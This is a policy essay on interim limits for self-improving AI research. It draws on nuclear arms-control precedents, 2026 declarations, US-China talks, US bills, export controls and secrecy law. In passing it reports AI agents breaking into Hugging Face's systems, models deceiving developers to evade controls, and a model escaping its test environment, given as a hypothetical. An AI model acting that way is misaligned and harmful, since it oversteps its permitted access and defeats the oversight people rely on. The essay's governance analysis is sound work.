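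Eisenhower let the formal American commitment to the nuclear test moratorium lapse on 31 December 1959 and promised only to give notice before resuming tests. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later, so it must have been preparing for months. Dozens of explosions followed that autumn, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but took longer to prepare a full series. In March 1962 President Kennedy said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests that year, more than in any other year.

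Treaty talks had meanwhile stalled over inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered three. The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks. The three governments signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests with its own instruments. The United States then tested only underground, but it held more tests after the treaty than before it.

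The moratorium probably helped by keeping the talks going and showing that both sides could stop. But it is a poor model for AI, because a laboratory can prepare for the end of a pause even more easily than a weapons programme can. The laboratory can write the code, collect the data and queue the experiments without breaking a promise not to run them. Large training runs resemble the atmospheric tests that the Partial Test Ban prohibited, which outsiders can detect, and small experiments resemble the underground tests it allowed. A treaty that covered only the research rivals can detect from outside would be quick to agree, but it would push much of the research out of sight.

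### The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969. They wanted a permanent treaty on defences against missiles and another on the missiles themselves, but could finish only the first. On 26 May 1972 they signed an Interim Agreement on the missiles instead. Under Article VIII, it would last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. Either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

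The agreement barred both sides from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. American submarines could carry at most 710 launchers and Soviet submarines at most 950, and some of those had to replace older missiles. There were no inspections on the ground. Each country checked the other with satellites and other means of its own, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide their launchers from them.

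Satellites could count launchers, but launchers were a poor measure of destructive power because the agreement set no limit on warheads per missile. The United States was already fitting its new Minuteman III with three independently aimed warheads. It deployed 550 of these missiles, so 550 permitted launchers carried 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union soon did the same, and both arsenals grew throughout the freeze. The negotiators had discussed a limit on multiple warheads but failed to agree on one, partly because the United States did not want to give up its lead in the technology. A cap on training compute likewise allows AI capability to grow when better algorithms yield more of it from each FLOP.

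The unequal totals also drew criticism in the United States. Supporters replied that American missiles were more accurate and carried more warheads, but Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to demand that any later treaty give the United States equal numbers. An interim limit on AI would probably provoke the same complaint, since any freeze leaves one country ahead on some measure.

The interim freeze gave the two governments time to negotiate a successor, though that took seven years. When the freeze expired in October 1977, both said they would keep observing it while they negotiated. They signed SALT II in June 1979. The US Senate never approved the treaty, so it never became law, but both countries broadly kept to its limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986.

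### The 2013 Joint Plan of Action with Iran

Iran and six powers (the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany) agreed on the Joint Plan of Action in Geneva on 24 November 2013. The formal talks had lasted about six weeks, but American and Iranian officials had already been meeting secretly in Oman for most of the year.

The plan ran for six months from 20 January 2014 and could be renewed. Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5%, to dilute or convert its roughly 200 kg of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, and to install no more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also stopped work on the main parts of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. In return it received sanctions relief worth about $7 billion, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money, which the six powers released in instalments. Inspectors from the International Atomic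 Energy Agency (IAEA) had daily access to the two enrichment plants and reported monthly on whether Iran was complying.

The parties extended the six-month plan twice in 2014 and kept it going through 2015, so it lasted almost two years. On 14 July 2015 they agreed on the full deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, and the Security Council endorsed it six days later. The United States pulled out in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

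Neither plan was a treaty. The 2013 text describes its commitments as "voluntary measures", which created no legal duty, so it was not an interim limit in the strict sense. It still held, with Iran being paid in instalments, inspectors on site every day, and the six powers able to restore the sanctions. This is fairly strong evidence that inspection and staged rewards can matter more than legal status in a short agreement. It is weaker evidence for a limit between equals, since the six powers accepted no limits on their own nuclear programmes.

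The plan also had a clause on research, which caused one of its few disputes. It allowed Iran to continue its "current enrichment R&D practices". In November 2014 the IAEA reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge, the IR-5, for the first time. Critics called this a breach. Iran denied it, but stopped after the United States raised the matter. The word "current" was too vague to settle whether testing a machine already on the site counted as existing practice. A clause that let AI laboratories continue their "current" use of models in research would keep raising the same question, unless the companies first filed a detailed description of how they were using models on the day the clause took effect.

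Under the plan, Iran's stock of 20% uranium, its material closest to weapons grade, was gone within six months. Critics, including Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who called the plan a "historic mistake", had feared that sanctions would collapse and Iran would keep most of its programme. They were right about the programme, since the plan left Iran's existing centrifuges running.

The three negotiations took very different amounts of time, and delay matters because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, it would drop by about 12% during six weeks of formal talks like those in Geneva, or by roughly half if one counts the secret talks from early 2013. It would fall sixteenfold over the two and a half years of SALT (3<sup>2.5</sup> ≈ 16) and nearly 200-fold over the almost five years from the opening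 of the test ban talks to the signature in Moscow, although a trend can't be trusted that far ahead. A limit that took as long to negotiate as SALT would have to regulate machines that hardly mattered when the talks began.

### What governments had signed by December 2026

Governments have so far used only the weakest legal form. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models came out on 21 September 2026, and by the next day leaders or ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed it.

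The signatories want companies to develop safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland contains no prohibitions. The tests come after a model exists, so a company could develop it by any method. States would meet only after someone had crossed a threshold, and the Call doesn't oblige anyone to stop there.

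The Paris declaration of 9 November is more detailed and covers a little more of what happens inside AI labs. The copy on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states, the original six plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, a word missing from the version that the Prime Minister of Canada posted the day before. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as weak.

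The declaration's closest thing to a limit is a promise by developers to have "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations", including during training and internal use. A laboratory can keep this promise by installing a shutdown switch and never using it, so it could still run automated research. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set for the whole life of a model. This commitment might be more useful, because a national authority could write a standard on AI that does AI research, and the companies that signed in Paris have already said they would comply. No authority had written such a standard, and the declaration would not make the promise to comply enforceable.

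Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines on AI in early September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 14 September he sent an open letter to countries and AI developers (CNA, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). He wrote that companies' self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" and asked the states that host frontier companies to require incident reports, check what AI systems can do and make companies assess their effects on human rights. He also wanted China and the United States to align their approaches so that competition between them does not become a "race to the bottom" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026, a UN News report).

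Campaigners have concentrated on another part of the letter, about recursive self-improvement, which the UN News report leaves out. AI Safety Connect writes that Türk asked companies to limit self-improvement. According to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), Türk urged countries to press companies to limit it until researchers have made it safe. On either account, he called for a restriction on research, which the heads of government did not do a week later. Türk has no power to impose such a restriction.

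The civil society Statement on RSI 2026, dated 24 September, outlines how governments could move from voluntary limits to a common rule. The signatories, 22 organisations by 28 September, want governments to use the companies' published thresholds for self-improvement to set "a common, independently verified threshold". They also want negotiations to open at once on international thresholds and an authority that can verify them. Starting from the companies' own thresholds would save drafting time, and a company would find it awkward to oppose a limit it had written. But each company may have set its threshold to suit itself, and a common rule could end up as loose as the loosest of them.

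One of those organisations, the Existential Risk Observatory, had already helped to design a treaty with a built-in trigger for pausing development. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. States would agree in advance that development must stop if the institutes called for it.

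The condition makes it easier for governments to sign the treaty without first agreeing on how dangerous self-improvement is. A government that thinks it is fairly safe expects the pause never to come, while one that thinks it is dangerous expects the pause soon. But the disagreement returns when the institutes have to decide what risk is unacceptable, probably in a hurry and under pressure from the country whose company is in the lead. The compute threshold also doesn't cover small experiments, so to serve as an interim limit on research, the treaty would need a second trigger, such as the use of AI agents to change a frontier model's training.

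### Where the United States and China stand

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in the article, expects the first meeting to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier model.

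In public, Trump has opposed new rules. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts these statements with his officials' actions. Bessent had met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York that week, in what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

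The talks have advanced since then, but toward sharing information rather than restraint. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information about who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

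The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced the understanding on military decisions, but Bessent's comments afterwards show that this understanding is far from a limit on research. He told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Lawder and Chiacu report that in the same week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

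Chinese officials sound more willing. Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control. In October his foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should be the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the United States (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). None of these officials proposed restricting any research. China has also founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as a pitch to developing countries for sharing AI more widely, which would be hard to combine with a strict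 limit.

Some Chinese experts would start with narrow agreements. The newsletter aisafetychina describes one who considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" with the United States unrealistic and prefers subjects where both countries clearly share the risk, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises. On 23 September, Amodei similarly suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify them. This approach would build trust and some of the systems needed for inspections. It might also use up the time that a research limit is supposed to provide, especially if governments treat the easy agreements as sufficient.

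### Who should go first

MIRI's draft agreement starts with the United States and China because they host the leading developers. Any limit without them would leave the most advanced research untouched. Two parties can also bargain faster than twenty, and others can join later. Three governments wrote the Partial Test Ban, and more than 100 states had signed it within months. France and China refused, and China tested its first bomb a year later, but neither was then close to the leading nuclear powers. With AI, a third country might catch up sooner if the leading developers' methods leak or their models are available to download.

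The alternative is a coalition of the willing, built from the states behind the Call and the Paris declaration. Its supporters can argue that the United States may not be ready for years, and that somebody has to write the text in the meantime. The coalition would have more leverage than its share of AI research suggests. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies many of the materials. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so a British law could directly regulate some frontier research. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement and to bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market. A market ban by the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan together would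 cost American companies a lot of revenue.

It would restrict research only loosely, though. A company could stop selling in Europe, or sell only older models there, and continue its experiments in California. Google could move researchers out of London. The coalition could also provoke the Trump administration, which has shown little patience for foreign rules on American technology. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, is a discouraging example because dozens of states have joined it but none of them has nuclear weapons.

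The two approaches can support each other if the coalition drafts a treaty and the United States and China decide whether to join it. The treaty could require its members to ban the restricted research at home immediately, and set out the terms on which the two powers could join later. Its entry into force should not depend on them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 required ratification by 44 named states, including both powers, and three decades later it was still not in force.

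A short bilateral agreement, later endorsed by the Security Council, would fit the stated preferences of the United States and China better than the other legal forms would. The Trump administration rejects global schemes but is willing to deal with Beijing directly, and China has accepted bilateral talks although it wants the UN to have a central role. The Council's vote would then extend the rule to countries that had no part in the talks. The 2015 Iran deal was also negotiated first, and the Council endorsed it within a week.

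Both governments would still need a reason to sign. The Joint Plan of Action worked partly because Iran got something in return for its restraint. According to Roytburg, looser controls on chips were among Xi's main requests in September, so they are the natural concession to offer. But chips shipped to China would stay there if the agreement collapsed, and until then they would add to the compute that inspectors have to watch. Rented computing power in data centres abroad would be a safer concession, because the supplier can log how the customer uses it and cut off access on the day of a breach. Offering it would require the Commerce Department to reverse part of what it did in November.

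The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Tariffs are likely to take up much of the agenda. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. He would start with an agreement between the United States and China to warn each other of incidents, but the two governments have not yet published a shared definition of a frontier model.

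## Writing the limit into national law

If Trump and Xi signed an interim limit, a researcher in San Francisco could legally ignore it until Congress, or an agency using powers from Congress, made it binding on her. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by requiring each party to ban people on its territory from doing what the convention prohibits, make violations a crime, and apply the criminal penalties to its own nationals abroad.

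The United States ratified that convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law to carry it out until October 1998. A one-year interim limit would have expired by then. To avoid this, the parties could draft their national laws during the negotiations and have the limit take effect once both laws are in place.

Copying the treaty's wording into a statute is quick but risky. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a Pennsylvania microbiologist had spread toxic chemicals on the doorknob, car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, whose thumb was burned. Prosecutors used the chemical weapons law, which repeats the very broad definition in the international convention. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly said that the law covered such local crimes. Judges might also read an AI law narrowly if it only repeated a treaty's phrase about research that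 advances towards superintelligence.

### Laws that start at release

Most existing AI law regulates products. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. A laboratory that trained a model for internal use only, to help design the next one, would have a good argument that the Act does not apply. The European Commission could reply that the next model is for sale, and that the Act's preamble excuses internal use only when it is not essential to a product or service for others.

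The Act does give the Commission some early warning. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which may be well before release. But the strongest measures in the Act are to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall it. The Commission has no express power to halt a research programme.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, likewise don't apply to companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Separate rules, in force since December 2023, do cover research. They require organisations to put ethically sensitive AI research projects before an ethics committee, and projects on a short national list need a second review by outside experts. The list includes certain highly autonomous decision-making systems. The government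 can add to it, so it probably wouldn't need a new law to require prior approval for AI that improves AI. The first review would still be weak, because the committee usually belongs to the institution whose work it judges.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, SB 53, also requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Officials can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a company breaks these rules, but they can't order it to stop an experiment.

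The incident reports also miss some research accidents. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Washington privacy think tank FPF, notes that most of the incidents state laws cover must involve actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The laws also cover models that deceive their developers to evade controls. If a research model escaped from its test environment without causing such harm or deceiving anyone, the company might not have to report it.

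SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would restrict research directly. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, explain that from 1 April 2027 it would cap the percentage of a company's compute that can go to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The cap and the bill's waiting period for new models would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

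A percentage cap is easy to copy into other countries' laws, but it lets research grow as the company does. Under a 40% cap, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 for research, and 800,000 after buying another million. An international limit would also need an absolute ceiling, or it would reward whichever country built data centres fastest.

Congress could also overrule California. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It would do so even if no federal limit on research replaced them.

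### What the bills in Congress could stop

Three federal AI bills were under discussion in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on whether a regulator could stop research before a company has released anything.

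| Proposal | Main control | Could it stop research before release? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Probably not, unless the power to block a model also covers internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Not through the approval rule, because a company that releases nothing needs no approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government tests before internal or external use, and limits on capability growth | Yes |

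The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main tools as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, gives its purpose as federal oversight of both "development and deployment", so it covered at least some research from the start. But if a company's framework allows fully automated research, an auditor who finds that the company has followed it has little to object to.

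In an accident in the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was using in research broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking new rules on keeping models contained. Such rules could apply long before a model's release. They would make research safer but might not slow it, since a company could still automate all of it inside a well-sealed data centre.

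Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require a licence only for releasing a model, although Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime. A company could keep its best model unreleased, use it to build a better one and apply for approval only for a weaker version it wanted to sell. The bill might even encourage this if approval were slow, because internal research would be the only profitable use of the model that needed no licence.

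The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development, and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. For example, CAISI could require the hypothetical laboratory whose agents run 240 experiments a night to have a person approve each change to the training code, or could limit the compute the agents use between approvals.

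For an interim limit, this delegation of power may matter more than any particular rule in the bill. If the United States and China agreed on a cap, CAISI could write it into regulations without waiting for a second act of Congress. A company would probably challenge the regulations, and the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. The draft's wording on inputs and growth is fairly clear but does not mention carrying out an international agreement. The sponsors could easily add that.

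Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the limits on research would begin in September 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers before then. The compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold during those 18 months (3<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 5.2), even at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

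The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs describing these as "targeted" powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". These powers are poorly suited to research that becomes dangerous over several months, when no single experiment looks like an emergency. The sponsors could bring forward only the powers over research and keep the 18 months for the testing regime, which needs staff and laboratories.

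Other bills cover smaller parts of the problem. Representative Khanna's planned ban on self-improving models would cover research, but he has published only a summary. A bill by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act that would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop their successors on their own. This tracking would give negotiators shared facts but no power to act on them.

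None of these bills had become law. Of the three main proposals, only the SAFE draft had a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Any bill that Congress did not pass before the new session opened on 3 January 2027 would have to start again.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The government already had one way to act within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it took both models offline. ABC News reported the company's announcement the same night in *Anthropic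 says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for something other companies may still do without one. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that this letter relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies".

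Lawyers disagreed about whether the law reached that far. People who use Claude receive answers from Anthropic's computers but never hold the model, and according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is doubtful that providing those answers counts as exporting or releasing the model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, had suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But according to the essay, the letter named the models but no such item, and an answer cannot have been released before anyone has asked for it.

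About two weeks later the department let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls export controls a "blunt tool" and notes that the second letter did little to settle the deeper questions about them. Both models were back by 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, treats the order as part of an unofficial licensing system. Executive Order 14409, from the same month, promised a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The administration had still not published the framework in October.

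The order showed that the government can act very quickly under existing powers, but it was poorly suited to limiting research. American staff could go on training and testing new models. The order restricted research only by excluding their foreign colleagues, because US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. The department could use this rule deliberately to slow a laboratory down, but that would exclude researchers by nationality and give them a reason to go home and work for a competitor.

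Export law also mostly exempts published information and basic research intended for publication. A company that could not share a training method with a colleague from Shanghai might therefore be free to post it online. An interim limit needs to do nearly the opposite, applying equally to citizens and foreigners and giving most weight to methods that would spread.

### Secrecy and free speech

A limit on research may also restrict what people write and teach. The MIRI draft would bar governments from supporting banned research, even by publishing it. An American court would judge any such law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom of scientific research.

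The strictest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act. Since 1946, it has made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

The government tested this rule in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, using public sources and interviews to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. In March, a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication. He wrote that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case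 before an appeals court had decided whether the rule was constitutional, and the article appeared in November.

A born-secret rule for AI would be even harder to keep. The government had built the first hydrogen bombs, and no private party could test a design. But thousands of people outside government already know how to train frontier models, and many of the methods are in published papers. A rule could therefore cover only new ideas, and a researcher who had one might break the law by telling a colleague before learning that it was secret. The statute before Judge Warren concerned a single kind of weapon, whereas a method for training AI may be just as useful for harmless work such as translation.

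The more modest Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets a defence agency have the Patent Office order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Breaking it can mean up to two years in prison, and inventors can ask for compensation. Around 6,000 orders are in effect. Yearly renewal would suit an interim limit because officials have to justify the secrecy again, and compensation would suit one because it gives researchers less reason to hide their work. But the Act applies only to patent applications, so AI companies can avoid it by using their methods as trade secrets.

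The most relevant dispute about software was over encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The US government treated encryption as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. It found that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much freedom to suppress that expression. The court then withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

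Neither decision protects everything that somebody does with a program. Starting a training run on 10,000 chips is an action, as is giving an AI agent permission to change its own training, and American courts let governments restrict actions for good reasons even when this incidentally burdens speech. A law requiring a license for those actions would be far more likely to survive in court than one requiring a license to publish papers about them. The drawback is that ideas could still spread, and many methods need so little compute that somebody abroad could try them almost at once.

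One compromise is to ask researchers to delay publication. After a quarrel in the late 1970s over papers on cryptography, a group of academics and officials recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send their work to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that makes and breaks codes, before publishing it. Authors could ignore its advice. This avoided a court case but depended on researchers trusting the agency. One member of the group, George Davida, whose cipher invention the government had briefly placed under a secrecy order in 1978, dissented.

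### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The NSA made a bigger request nearly half a century later. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found using AI, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA also urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after the disclosures.

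The companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December. In it, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The government had no obvious law it could use to enforce the reported request. Cryptography has no born-secret rule, and the government cannot issue an order under the Invention Secrecy Act to a company that does not apply for a patent. Export controls might have kept the findings from foreigners but would not have stopped the research. The request therefore depended on voluntary cooperation, and the companies complied with part of it.

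Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She reasoned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If an American company finds a weakness and stops there, a foreign intelligence service with a similar model may find it too, and users will not know they need a stronger code.

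Her argument is persuasive for cryptography, where finding a weakness is usually the first step towards repairing it. It is less persuasive for research on self-improving AI, because a better training method makes models more capable but does not by itself show anyone how to control them. Her point about other countries still applies to AI, and it counts against a pause by two American companies and in favour of a limit that their rivals would also have to observe. Drafters could therefore exempt research that finds and fixes flaws in existing software, while restricting what companies may do to the model that finds them.

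### Criminal penalties

The SAFE AI Act would rely on civil penalties, mainly fines. MIRI's draft agreement requires each party to prohibit and prevent restricted research but leaves the punishment to national law. Scher thinks the punishment could plausibly include prison. He expects criminalisation to reduce frontier research to about 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, investors would withdraw, and the work would carry a stigma. He calls the figure an informal estimate that is "speculative and sensitive to the credibility of enforcement".

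Progress might slow by less than this fall in effort suggests, because researchers in a crowded field often duplicate each other's work and those who remained could choose the most promising ideas. If progress were proportional to effort, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take between 10 and 100 years. If it instead rose with the square root of effort, 10% of the effort would yield 32% of the old pace (√0.1) and 1% would yield 10%, so a year's worth would take roughly 3 to 10 years. The square root is only an illustration, but even on that assumption the ban would leave enough time to negotiate a treaty.

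The estimate could be wrong for two reasons. It assumes that people do the research, but Scher himself expects AI systems to do much of it by the time an agreement takes effect. The threat of prison would not deter an AI system, and one person willing to take the risk could direct hundreds of copies. The estimate also fits companies better than governments. OpenAI would obey a criminal law, but the officials who are supposed to enforce it would protect a secret state project.

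Countries have made research a crime before. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he edited the genes of embryos from which babies were born. China had no specific law against this, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned human embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The new offence covers a specific physical act that a scientist is unlikely to commit by accident.

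A researcher could easily break a vague AI rule by accident if it depended on whether her experiment "would" make models much more capable. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. It makes more sense to reserve prison for acts that show intent, such as hiding a training run, falsifying a declaration or switching off required logs, and to punish honest mistakes about the boundary with fines or an order to stop. Researchers should also be able to ask for a ruling before they begin and rely on it afterwards. Otherwise, safety researchers might give up lawful projects that resembled banned ones.

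A serious objection is that officials could misuse the law for political ends without any change to its wording. An official who can stop dangerous research can also stop a company that has annoyed the president, or approve a friendly company's projects faster. The government issued the June order in an unpublished letter to a company already in dispute with the administration, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Outsiders therefore had no good way to check the motive for the order. A law on research could require officials to publish each order, with technical secrets removed, and to defend it before a judge within days. It could also make an order lapse after a month unless an independent technical panel confirmed the danger. These safeguards would slow enforcement a little, but a company is more likely to accept inspectors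 if it can challenge their decisions.

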